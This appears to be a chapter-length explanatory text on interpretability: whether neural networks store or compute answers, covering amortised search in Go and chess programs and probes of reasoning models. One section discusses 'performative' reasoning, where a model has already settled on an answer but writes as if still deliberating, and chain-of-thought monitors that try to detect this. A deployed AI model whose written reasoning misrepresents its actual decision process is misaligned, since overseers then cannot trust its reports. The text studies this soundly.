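When DeepSeek added two facts wrongly despite the filler, both numbers were usually still readable in its activations, but the sum was missing. The network had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them. The question may fully determine the answer, but a simple probe cannot read a result that no layer has computed, even if it is trained on more labels.

Addition is a slightly misleading example because a linear probe could do the adding itself if the activations encode the two numbers suitably. The probe could not compose a thousand permutations or carry out a long series of squarings, so getting answers to problems like those requires letting the model keep computing.

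The set of such problems changes from one model to the next. Filler did not help a commercial model in 2023, but it nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-fact questions. Large models now combine two facts from a prompt without error, while the 8-billion-parameter models in *Physics of Language Models* were close to guessing on a similar task. The two tests also differ in other ways. Greater depth probably explains only part of the improvement. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open models has grown slowly, so much of the improvement must come from better use of the available layers or from having more results in memory. Size doesn't help on every task. On Detkov and colleagues' random networks, models from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters all showed the same collapse at two connections.

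When a probe fails to find an answer, it is worth repeating the question or adding filler and probing again before concluding that a single pass can't compute the answer. If the answer then appears, the network can compute it within its fixed depth.

Developers can also change the depth itself. A *looped* transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, and other designs pass hidden states from one step to the next without turning them into words. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that revises a whole stretch of text over many rounds. Its depth is at most 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if the intermediate drafts count as readable text, and up to 28.6 times if they do not. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's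 depth. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 steps, and Sheffield and colleagues calculate that even fairly small models that reason in hidden states could far exceed the depth of any of them.

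## How answers found by search are trained into the network

A network's fixed depth limits what it can work out in one pass, but it doesn't limit the computation used to choose its weights. During training, a slow search can find good answers to millions of questions, and the network can learn to give those answers in a single pass. Researchers call this *amortisation*, by analogy with spreading a large cost over many years. Developers run the searches once, and every later use of the network benefits.

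Amortisation is easiest to study in board games because researchers can switch off a game program's search and measure how well its network plays alone.

### The training loop of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and knowing only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how its network takes a position and returns, in one pass, a list p with a probability for each possible move and a number v that estimates who will win. The value of v ranges from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network is both a *policy network*, which suggests moves, and a *value network*, which evaluates positions.

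To choose a move, the program uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the tree, always taking the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+U(s,a),\qquad U(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, P is the probability that the network gave the move, and N is the number of earlier visits. The program therefore starts with the moves that the network rated most probable, but their bonus U shrinks with each visit, so it soon switches to other moves if these lead to bad positions. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. After 1,600 simulations, the program turns the visit counts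 into a new list of probabilities, π, which gives the most visited moves the highest values.

The program plays whole games against itself this way and records π for every position, along with the eventual winner z. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term makes v predict the winner, the second makes p match the search's probabilities, and the third keeps the weights small.

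Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B only 0.1. The simulations find a strong reply to A, and of 1,600 visits, 1,200 go to B and 300 to A. If π is proportional to the visits, it gives B 0.75 and A about 0.19, and training moves p towards those figures. When a similar position comes up later, the network ranks B first without any search. The next search also starts by favouring B, so it can use its simulations to explore what happens after B.

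Silver and colleagues held a tournament after training the network for 40 days on 29 million games. One player used no search and played the network's most probable move. They rated the players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

| Go program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
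| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched for five seconds per move on 176 graphics processors. Adding search to the network raised its rating by 2,130 Elo points. If the Elo formula holds for a gap this large, the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program.

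AlphaGo Zero also learned *ladders* only late in training, which is surprising because human beginners learn them early. Ladders are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. Each step is simple, but there can be dozens in succession, which is perhaps easier for a person counting moves than for a network with a fixed number of layers.

### Chess without search

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used the same training loop for chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried a more direct form of amortisation. They took 10 million human chess games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to evaluate the legal moves in every position for 50 milliseconds each. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish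 about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict the evaluations.

The largest transformer had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It chose a move by evaluating each legal move in a separate pass and taking the best, without examining the opponent's replies. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for Stockfish. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move of the solution was right. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the transformer must have learned something more general than a list of positions.

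The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more than people do. It also sometimes switched between winning plans until it lost its advantage, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the transformer's top moves in overwhelmingly winning positions.

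Among smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, deeper ones solved more puzzles, up to a point. The network with 2 layers solved 55 per cent, the one with 8 solved 80 per cent and the one with 16 solved 81 per cent, but increasing the depth to 32 layers brought no further gain.

Networks can also store judgments about the distant future. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the team behind the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, describes a network that recognises *fortresses*, defensive positions that the stronger side can never break. Search has trouble identifying a fortress by playing out moves, because the stronger side's advantage never visibly disappears.

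### Look-ahead within one pass

A network that plays this well might recognise good moves from the look of the position, or it might calculate a few moves ahead in its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated this in Leela's policy network, a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move two turns later. (Each player's move counts as one turn.)

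The researchers first tested which squares mattered. They altered each position slightly to change Leela's answer while hardly affecting the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing its activations at one square and layer with those from the altered position. Doing this in layer 10 at the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) typically did as much damage as reducing the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. No other square had nearly as large an effect, except the altered square and the square where the first move lands.

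They also found a part of the attention mechanism that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single attention weight between those squares to zero substantially reduced the probability of the right move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Given the square where the first move landed, a simple probe could predict where the third would land with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random weights, so most of the accuracy depended on what Leela had learned in training.

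Training on search results therefore gave Leela's network both a collection of good moves and a way to calculate some continuations for itself. The solutions to these puzzles count as represented, but, as with 17 × 24, the network may compute them afresh in each pass. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead and did not test whether Leela compares alternative lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that it does, and that it can process information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

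### Concepts taught to grandmasters

A network may learn things from search that people don't know. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that probes can find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although the network was never trained on human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later looked for concepts that human players lack, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

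They represent a concept as a direction **v** in the network's activations and use the search tree to find candidates. For a given position, the tree contains the line of play that the search preferred and others that it rejected. The researchers look for the **v** with the smallest total weight that satisfies

$$\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf z_t^{+}\;\ge\;\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every step }t,$$

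where **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. Such a direction may correspond to something that the preferred plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reverse the inequality.

Most candidates are useless, so the study applies two filters. The first keeps concepts that are *teachable*, meaning that another network improves faster at positions involving the concept after seeing examples of it. The second keeps concepts that are *novel*, meaning that they contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In a preprint of the study, the first filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates and the second removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 per cent.

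Schut and colleagues then tested the surviving concepts on four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions. In one position, most players would use a rook to capture a pawn or piece near the enemy king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and slowly moves its forces to the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage. After studying how AlphaZero played such positions, the grandmasters found its moves more often than before. The sample is tiny, and the filters had selected concepts that were easy to teach, so the experiment provides little evidence about the other 98 per cent of concepts. But it shows that a network can learn something a program discovered through search, and that people can then learn at least part of it from the network.

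### Training written reasoning into a language model

Language models can search by attempting a problem many times. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model writes several chains of thought for each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful chains more likely. The model corresponds to the policy network and the repeated attempts to the tree search.

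This training reduces the search among many possible chains of reasoning, but the model still writes out the steps within each chain. If it used to need 50 attempts and now needs one, the answer takes less computation to derive, but it is still derivable rather than represented. It becomes represented only through a different kind of training, which removes the written steps.

An early attempt, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a network to predict, from the question alone, the hidden states of a teacher model that was writing out its reasoning. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) introduced a simpler method. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, a model might first learn to write the partial products 48 and 360 and then the answer, 408. The researchers then remove part of the reasoning and fine-tune the model again, repeating this until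 it writes 408 straight after the equals sign. According to the paper, written steps normally guide the model during training and serve as a scratchpad during use, and this method keeps the guidance while gradually removing the scratchpad.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyzes the process mathematically for *parity*, the problem of deciding whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. For 16 bits, the model first learns to write 15 results, which are the parities of eight pairs, four groups of four, two groups of eight, and finally all 16 bits. These results form a tree, and training then removes the intermediate ones in blocks that follow its levels. At the end, the model computes the parity in its layers.

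This is the pairing method from the five-cup problem. Training with the written steps can lead the network to this method, while training on questions and answers alone often fails to. Repeated squaring has no known shortcut of this kind, so removing the written steps for that problem would leave the network with more sequential work than its layers can do.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

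Training on successful chains might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might only make the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability q per attempt, its chance of success within k attempts is

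$$1-(1-q)^k$$

Suppose a base model, before reinforcement learning, has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of two problems on any one attempt. Its pass@1, the average chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is 1 per cent, and its pass@256, the average chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, is 92 per cent. If reinforcement learning raises the chance per attempt to 60 per cent on one problem and lowers it to 0.01 per cent on the other, pass@1 rises to 30 per cent, but pass@256 falls to 51 per cent because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

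Yue and colleagues found this pattern on every benchmark they examined. Trained models did better for small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Lucky guesses do not explain this, because for 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics questions that the base model solved, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. The researchers conclude that current RLVR makes the base model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. *Distillation*, which trains a model on the reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the student could solve.

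Reinforcement learning can create ability, since AlphaGo Zero started from random play. The difference may lie in what each system trains on. In self-play, every game has a winner, so every game provides a signal, and the opponent improves along with the program. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models trained on fixed sets of problems and learned only from their own attempts. If every attempt at a problem fails, training has no successful chain of reasoning to strengthen.

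*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this obstacle. The method uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the limit of a model's ability, provides guidance from a teacher on them, and then applies reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The new reasoning patterns came from the teacher, however, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation. The result shows that reinforcement learning can help extend what a model can solve, but not that a model can do this unaided. Yue and colleagues also expect that larger training runs and better exploration might change their result, and the models they studied were small by today's standards.

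The dispute depends partly on how many attempts should count. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has the ability at k = 1,000 but probably not at k = 10. Pass@k also assumes that someone or something can recognise the correct attempt. For a user who cannot check the answers, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time is an improvement on one that is right 1 per cent of the time, even if both can reach the same solutions.

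### What the network still leaves to search

Whether an answer is stored or must be computed depends on how far the model's training has gone, as well as on the question. Ruoss and colleagues' comparison of two generations of chess programs illustrates this. With search, the programs ran 400 simulations per move. Without search, a program can choose a move with its policy network or use its value network to compare the positions after each legal move.

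| Chess program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network alone | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network alone | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 2,858 | 99.6% |

Leela's value network alone solves about as many puzzles as AlphaZero does with search, and plays almost as well. Leela's network can therefore immediately give many answers that AlphaZero had to search for. Search still improves Leela by 440 points, because a search that starts from better judgments reaches answers that neither network could give without search. The programs differ in design and training, so the table does not measure amortisation alone.

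The gap persists partly because improving the network also improves the search it is learning to predict. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Ruoss and colleagues' transformer had a fixed target and still fell short of Stockfish. Amortisation is also limited by how well the network generalises. Training on the factors of a million 300-digit numbers might store those answers, but it would probably help little with factoring another number.

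Leela's policy network sometimes ranks the right move first in a middle layer but not in its final output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, call positions where this happens *forgotten puzzles*. They used the logit lens to see which move each layer favoured, and collected 8,648 clear examples, nearly half of which end in checkmate. Leela's internal look-ahead still works in these positions, but its last layers favour safe moves, and most of the solutions involve a sacrifice. When the researchers shifted the activations to reduce this preference for safe moves, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

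Leela's training objective did not favour these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93 per cent of its visits went to the right move. Such positions had probably never come up in training, and the network applied to them a preference that suits ordinary games. Its own evaluations could also have exposed the error, since in 97 per cent of cases it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose.

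The policy network failed about 1,140 of the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues had used. Sandmann and colleagues' figures imply that about 450 of these were forgotten puzzles, while no layer favoured the solution in the other 690 or so. Reducing the network's caution also solved about a third of this second group, so a single pass could sometimes find a solution that no layer had originally favoured. Search was still far more effective, as Leela failed only about 40 of the 10,000 puzzles with 400 simulations.

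## When the final answer becomes readable during written reasoning

A reasoning model does much of its searching in writing, so the point at which its answer becomes readable is evidence about whether the answer was stored or had to be computed.

Researchers who find an answer early in a model's reasoning often say the model already "knows" it, which can mean three things. An answer is *decodable* if some reader can recover it from what the model has computed so far. The model has *settled* on an answer if further reasoning would not change it. The remaining reasoning is *unnecessary* if stopping now would not make the model's answers worse. Suppose a model first leans towards option B, then switches to option C, the right answer, after another page of reasoning. B was decodable at the start, but the model had not settled on it, and the extra page was necessary.

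### Three ways to get an early answer

Suppose a model will write 100 sentences about a multiple-choice question, and a researcher wants to know what it would conclude after the first 20. One option is to train a probe on other questions to predict the model's eventual choice from its activations, then apply the probe to the activations up to that point. The probe doesn't affect what the model writes, but it needs training examples and a fixed list of possible answers.

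Another option is *forced answering*. The researcher cuts the text off after sentence 20, adds a marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and reads the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D. Removing all the reasoning gives the model's direct answer. Forced answering needs no training, but it interrupts the model, which might otherwise have kept weighing the options.

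The researcher can also show the 20 sentences to a second language model, called a *chain-of-thought monitor*, and ask it which option the first model will choose. The monitor has only the text, as a human reader would.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used all three methods to look for *performative* reasoning, in which a model has become confident of its answer but continues to write as if it were still working on the question. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a shorter account from the interpretability company where most of the researchers work, defines performativity at a position t in the reasoning as a gap in accuracy:

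$$\text{performativity}(t)=\text{Acc}_{\text{probe or forced answer}}(t)-\text{Acc}_{\text{monitor}}(t)$$

Accuracy here means agreement with the model's own eventual answer, whether or not that answer is right. If the probe predicts the eventual answer to 80 per cent of the questions after 20 sentences and the monitor predicts 30 per cent, performativity at that point is the difference, 50 percentage points. Goodfire adds that "performative" does not imply deception. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to right answers, but it does not reward a model for stating its conclusion promptly.

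The size of the gap also depends on how cautious the monitor is. Boppana and colleagues told their monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, not to solve the question on its own and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference. A probe always picks an option, so it gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If "N/A" counts as a miss, a gap of 25 points at the very start would reflect only the probe's guessing.

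### Recall questions and harder questions

The two main models in the study were DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. The researchers used two tests, MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. MMLU-Redux questions mostly require recall. The researchers trained their probes on some MMLU-Redux questions, tested them on 528 others, and then applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond.

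On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers predicted the eventual choice accurately from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor was less accurate at first and then caught up. Some probes did better than chance while the model was still processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually together.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses show the difference. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was more than 90 per cent confident of option B as soon as the prompt ended, and its confidence did not change while the model wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times. The other question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe initially favoured B, which fits the older Python 2, and its confidence in B rose to 90 per cent, although B was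 wrong and the model had not settled on it. At step 38 the model noticed the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Both questions come from MMLU-Redux, so the contrast between the two tests holds only on average.

These results fit the distinction between stored and computed answers. If the weights hold a fact and the question brings it into the activations, reasoning adds little, and a reader can find the answer at once. If the answer depends on several inferences, no early activation can contain it, so the probe cannot find it until the model has worked it out in the text. The probes' training on the other test does not seem to fully explain why they did worse on GPQA-Diamond. Forced answering involves no training and followed the same pattern, and further training on 19 questions from GPQA-Diamond left the DeepSeek-R1 probe's average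 accuracy at 68 per cent.

Boppana and colleagues also compare how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracies rise during the reasoning, and call the difference between the slopes the *performativity rate*. It is zero if both accuracies rise equally fast, even if the probe is much more accurate throughout. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.435 and 0.227, so the difference between easy and hard questions was much smaller for that model.

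One model can recall an answer that another has to work out by reasoning. The researchers repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Averaged over the full reasoning, probe accuracy was 55 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 73 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model and 88 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 itself. For the smallest model, probe accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Larger models probably store more of the answers in their weights, although these models also differ in how they were built.

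The text gives some indication of whether a model is still undecided. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent from start to finish. Signs of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation, such as "wait", were less than half as frequent in these responses as in the others, at 0.020 per step against 0.045. But they did not reliably come just before or after a shift in the probe's confidence, and the pattern varied with the model and the test.

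### Why the probe has to read many tokens

A linear probe on a single token's activations failed at this task. Its best accuracy on DeepSeek-R1 was 31.85 per cent, barely above guessing. The probes that succeeded were *attention probes*, which reached 87.98 per cent. In its simplest form, an attention probe takes a weighted average of the activations h_j of all the tokens up to position t:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot h_j}}{\sum_{k\le t}e^{\,q\cdot h_k}},\qquad \text{option scores}=W\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_j h_j$$

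Training sets q, which determines how much each token counts, and W, which turns the weighted average into a score for each option. The 87.98 per cent is an average over all positions in the reasoning. A probe that performed at chance in the first half and perfectly in the second would score about 64 per cent, so the result can't come from the end of the text alone.

The most likely explanation is that the network holds the answer at certain tokens and does not copy it to all the others. Copying is unnecessary because attention can retrieve the answer from earlier tokens when the model writes it. A researcher who probes an arbitrary token could therefore miss an answer that is present a few hundred tokens earlier. The single-token probe also had a harder task than the probes in earlier sections. Its one set of weights had to work at every point in a long text, while the earlier probes always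 read the same point in a statement.

But an attention probe might combine scattered hints that the model has not yet combined. To check that their probe was not solving the questions by itself, Boppana and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. That check is weak, because nothing trained on random labels could predict real answers to new questions. Forced answering provides better evidence, because the model produces the answer itself. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, forced answers were about as accurate as the probes and slightly better at the start. For the smallest models, the probes were much more accurate than forced answers. The researchers suspect that cutting the text off puts a small model in an unfamiliar situation, but the probe may also have been combining information that the model had not.

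### The final answer or the next word

A reasoning model often writes about several candidate answers before choosing one. Just before it writes a candidate's name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it, so a probe for the final answer could be detecting only the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, designed a test that distinguishes detecting the final answer from detecting the next word.

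DecisionDepth is a synthetic task in which the model follows a chain of rules to pick one of several candidates. The candidates play identical roles in the prompt, so no surface feature marks the right one. Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, answered 98.7 per cent of the questions correctly when it wrote out its reasoning. A probe applied at the end of the prompt identified the final answer no more often than chance, which suggests that the model had to compute it.

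Han and colleagues then looked for places where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. At exactly the same tokens, they trained one probe to predict M, the candidate the model would mention next, and another to predict F, its final answer. With K candidates, guessing gets F right with probability 1/K. Since M is always a wrong candidate here, a probe that merely excluded the right one would get M with probability 1/(K−1). The *emission gap* compares the two accuracies after subtracting these baselines:

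$$\Delta_{\text{emit}}=\Big[\text{Acc}(M)-\mathbb E\big[\tfrac{1}{K-1}\big]\Big]-\Big[\text{Acc}(F)-\mathbb E\big[\tfrac1K\big]\Big]$$

The probes predicted the next mention with an accuracy of 0.966, against a baseline of 0.234, and the final answer with an accuracy of 0.221, against a baseline of 0.186. The improvement over baseline was therefore about 0.70 larger for the next mention than for the final answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, this difference was 0.575. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. The probe's accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before.

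A failure to find F could also mean that the probe was too weak. To test this, the researchers added the right candidate's representation to the activations at a tenth of full strength, and the probe's accuracy rose to 0.317. The probe could therefore detect fairly faint signals of that form, though the model might encode its final answer differently.

The result reversed when Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with its reasoning mode on and an attention probe read the whole text so far. At positions where the next letter mentioned differed from the final answer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 points and the probe for the next mention beat its baseline by 23. The final-answer probe was already 40 points above its baseline before the model had referred to any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80 per cent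 of the time and the right answer only 11.5 per cent. The probe was therefore predicting the answer the model would give, which is not always the best answer that the model's activations might support.

Han and colleagues do not say what caused the reversal, because the two settings used different models, tasks, prompts, positions and probes, and the model was in its reasoning mode in only one of them. They tried to separate these factors by testing two models on both tasks with the same method. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next mention did not train properly with either model. In a trial run with Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 probes improved on their own training data, so the researchers computed no results for that task. They note that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is missing. On MMLU, an exploratory test of Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer,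 which suggests that the choice of model does not fully explain the reversal.

The difference between stored and computed answers could explain the reversal. Many MMLU answers are facts that a model can recall while reading the question, so the final answer is available throughout the reasoning. In DecisionDepth, the model has to work through the rules first. But the difference between the probes may matter just as much. In an earlier attempt with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on MMLU-Redux, Han and colleagues used a probe that pooled only the last 64 tokens. Its accuracy a quarter of the way through the reasoning was 0.294, against a baseline of 0.267. If the model encoded the answer while reading the question, the 64-token window would no longer have covered those tokens by that point.

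### Commitment points

A high probe score does not show whether the model might still change its answer. Forced answering gives more direct evidence, because researchers can repeat it after every sentence and see when the answer stops changing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this with three reasoning models on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They discarded every case in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so nearly all the remaining answers were ones it could not produce immediately.

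Let p_i be the model's confidence in the answer it gives when the text stops after sentence i. Confidence did not usually grow steadily. It stayed near the level it had without any reasoning and then jumped, often within a single sentence, to the level it had at the end. The researchers call this sentence the *commitment boundary*:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

In GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Many solutions also contained confident guesses that the model later dropped. Solutions with at least one such guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for the others. Forcing the model to answer midway through its reasoning can therefore produce a confident mistake that it would have corrected.

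Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, often reached the boundary after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68 per cent. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the model family rather than on the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered a great deal. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer directly, which removed most of the easy recall questions on which the other study had found the largest gaps. That leaves the reasoning a model writes after it has computed an answer, which may vary between families because developers trained their models to do different amounts of checking.

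To test whether the later text matters, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to AIME problems, which are harder competition questions. They either changed numbers in the text up to the boundary and removed the rest, or changed numbers only in the text after it.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged: changes before the boundary | Answer unchanged: changes after the boundary |
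|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. In the right-hand column the model still had an intact derivation to rely on, while in the middle column it had only the damaged one. When half of the later numbers were changed, 28 per cent of the answers changed too, so the model evidently still takes the later text into account. The later text usually makes no difference because it usually agrees with the earlier text.

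Researchers identify the boundary in hindsight, by comparing each forced answer with the model's final answer. If a check at the end had overturned the answer, they would have compared the forced answers with the new one. An early boundary therefore shows that the checks did not change the outcome in these solutions, but not that they couldn't have. The wording of the reasoning is little help in recognising the boundary as it happens, since sentences beginning with words like "wait" and "but" were about as common after it as before it.

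### How far ahead the activations reach

If the answer appears abruptly, the model presumably did not work out in advance how to reach it. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Liyan Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 kinds of task. Their probe, Tele-Lens, passes a single token's activations through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer. It can predict the final answer, the next few tokens or the total length of the reasoning.

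One task was a version of parity, in which the model went through a sequence digit by digit to say whether a given digit occurred an even or an odd number of times. The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks, which should have made planning easier. The probe assigned the correct answer probabilities of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 with three, two and one digits left to count, and 0.97 once the model had counted the last digit. Qwen3-32B, which had no special training, showed the same jump. The probe found no sign of the answer with one digit left, even though the whole sequence was in the prompt and the model was a single trivial step away.

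Other measures also pointed to a short horizon. The probe's top five guesses included the actual token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but not for later ones. On most tasks, the activations at the start poorly predicted how long the reasoning would be. Parity was an exception, but there the reasoning length depends on the length of the sequence, which the model can see in the prompt.

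On questions of knowledge and common sense, the probe did find a signal for the final answer within the first few tokens. This signal was less accurate than the model's direct answers, and Xu and colleagues interpret it as a rough impression rather than the result of hidden reasoning. But the probe read only one token at a time, so the model may have had better information elsewhere. That objection is weaker for parity, because the model's direct answers there were also close to guesses.

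In the parity task, the last necessary step comes at the end of the written reasoning, so the answer becomes readable there. In Scalena and colleagues' mathematics problems, the model finishes the decisive step earlier and then checks it, so the jump in readability comes somewhere in the middle. In both studies, the answer becomes readable at about the point where the model has written the steps needed to reach it, as expected if each forward pass can add only a limited number of steps.

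### Predicting whether the answer will be right

Some probes, like those that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied to questions alone, predict only whether the model's answer will be right, which is much less information than the answer itself. For example, a probe might predict with near certainty that an attempt to factor a 300-digit number will fail, without helping anyone find the factors.

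In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided long chains of thought at words like "wait" and "alternatively" into segments that each reached an answer. They then trained small probes on the activations at the end of each segment to predict whether its answer was right. For an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by only 3 percentage points on average. Probes did much worse on a comparable model that wasn't trained in long reasoning.

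The probes could make this prediction before the model had written the answer. They were right about 65 per cent of the time a tenth of the way into a segment, about 69 per cent halfway through, and 79 per cent at the end. Most of the gain after the halfway point came near the answer.

As with truth probes, using these probes on questions that nobody can grade depends on transfer from other questions. Transfer worked well between two sets of mathematics problems, but a probe trained on school mathematics reached only 0.56 on logic puzzles, where even a probe trained on the puzzles reached only 0.67. Confidence transferred less well than the ability to separate right from wrong answers. A probe trained on logic puzzles did this quite well on AIME problems, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its confidence was off by 31 points on average.

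*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports an even earlier signal. After Qwen3-8B had written only four tokens of reasoning about a mathematics problem, a linear probe predicted whether it would succeed with an AUROC of 0.84. The probe could have done much of this by recognising hard problems. The model solved 85.1 per cent of the easy half of the problems and 32.1 per cent of the hard half, so a probe that detected only which half a problem belonged to would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The real probe did detect something more, since it scored 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. But David stopped the model after 512 tokens, so some of the failures were probably unfinished solutions, which a probe could predict by estimating how much work a problem needed.

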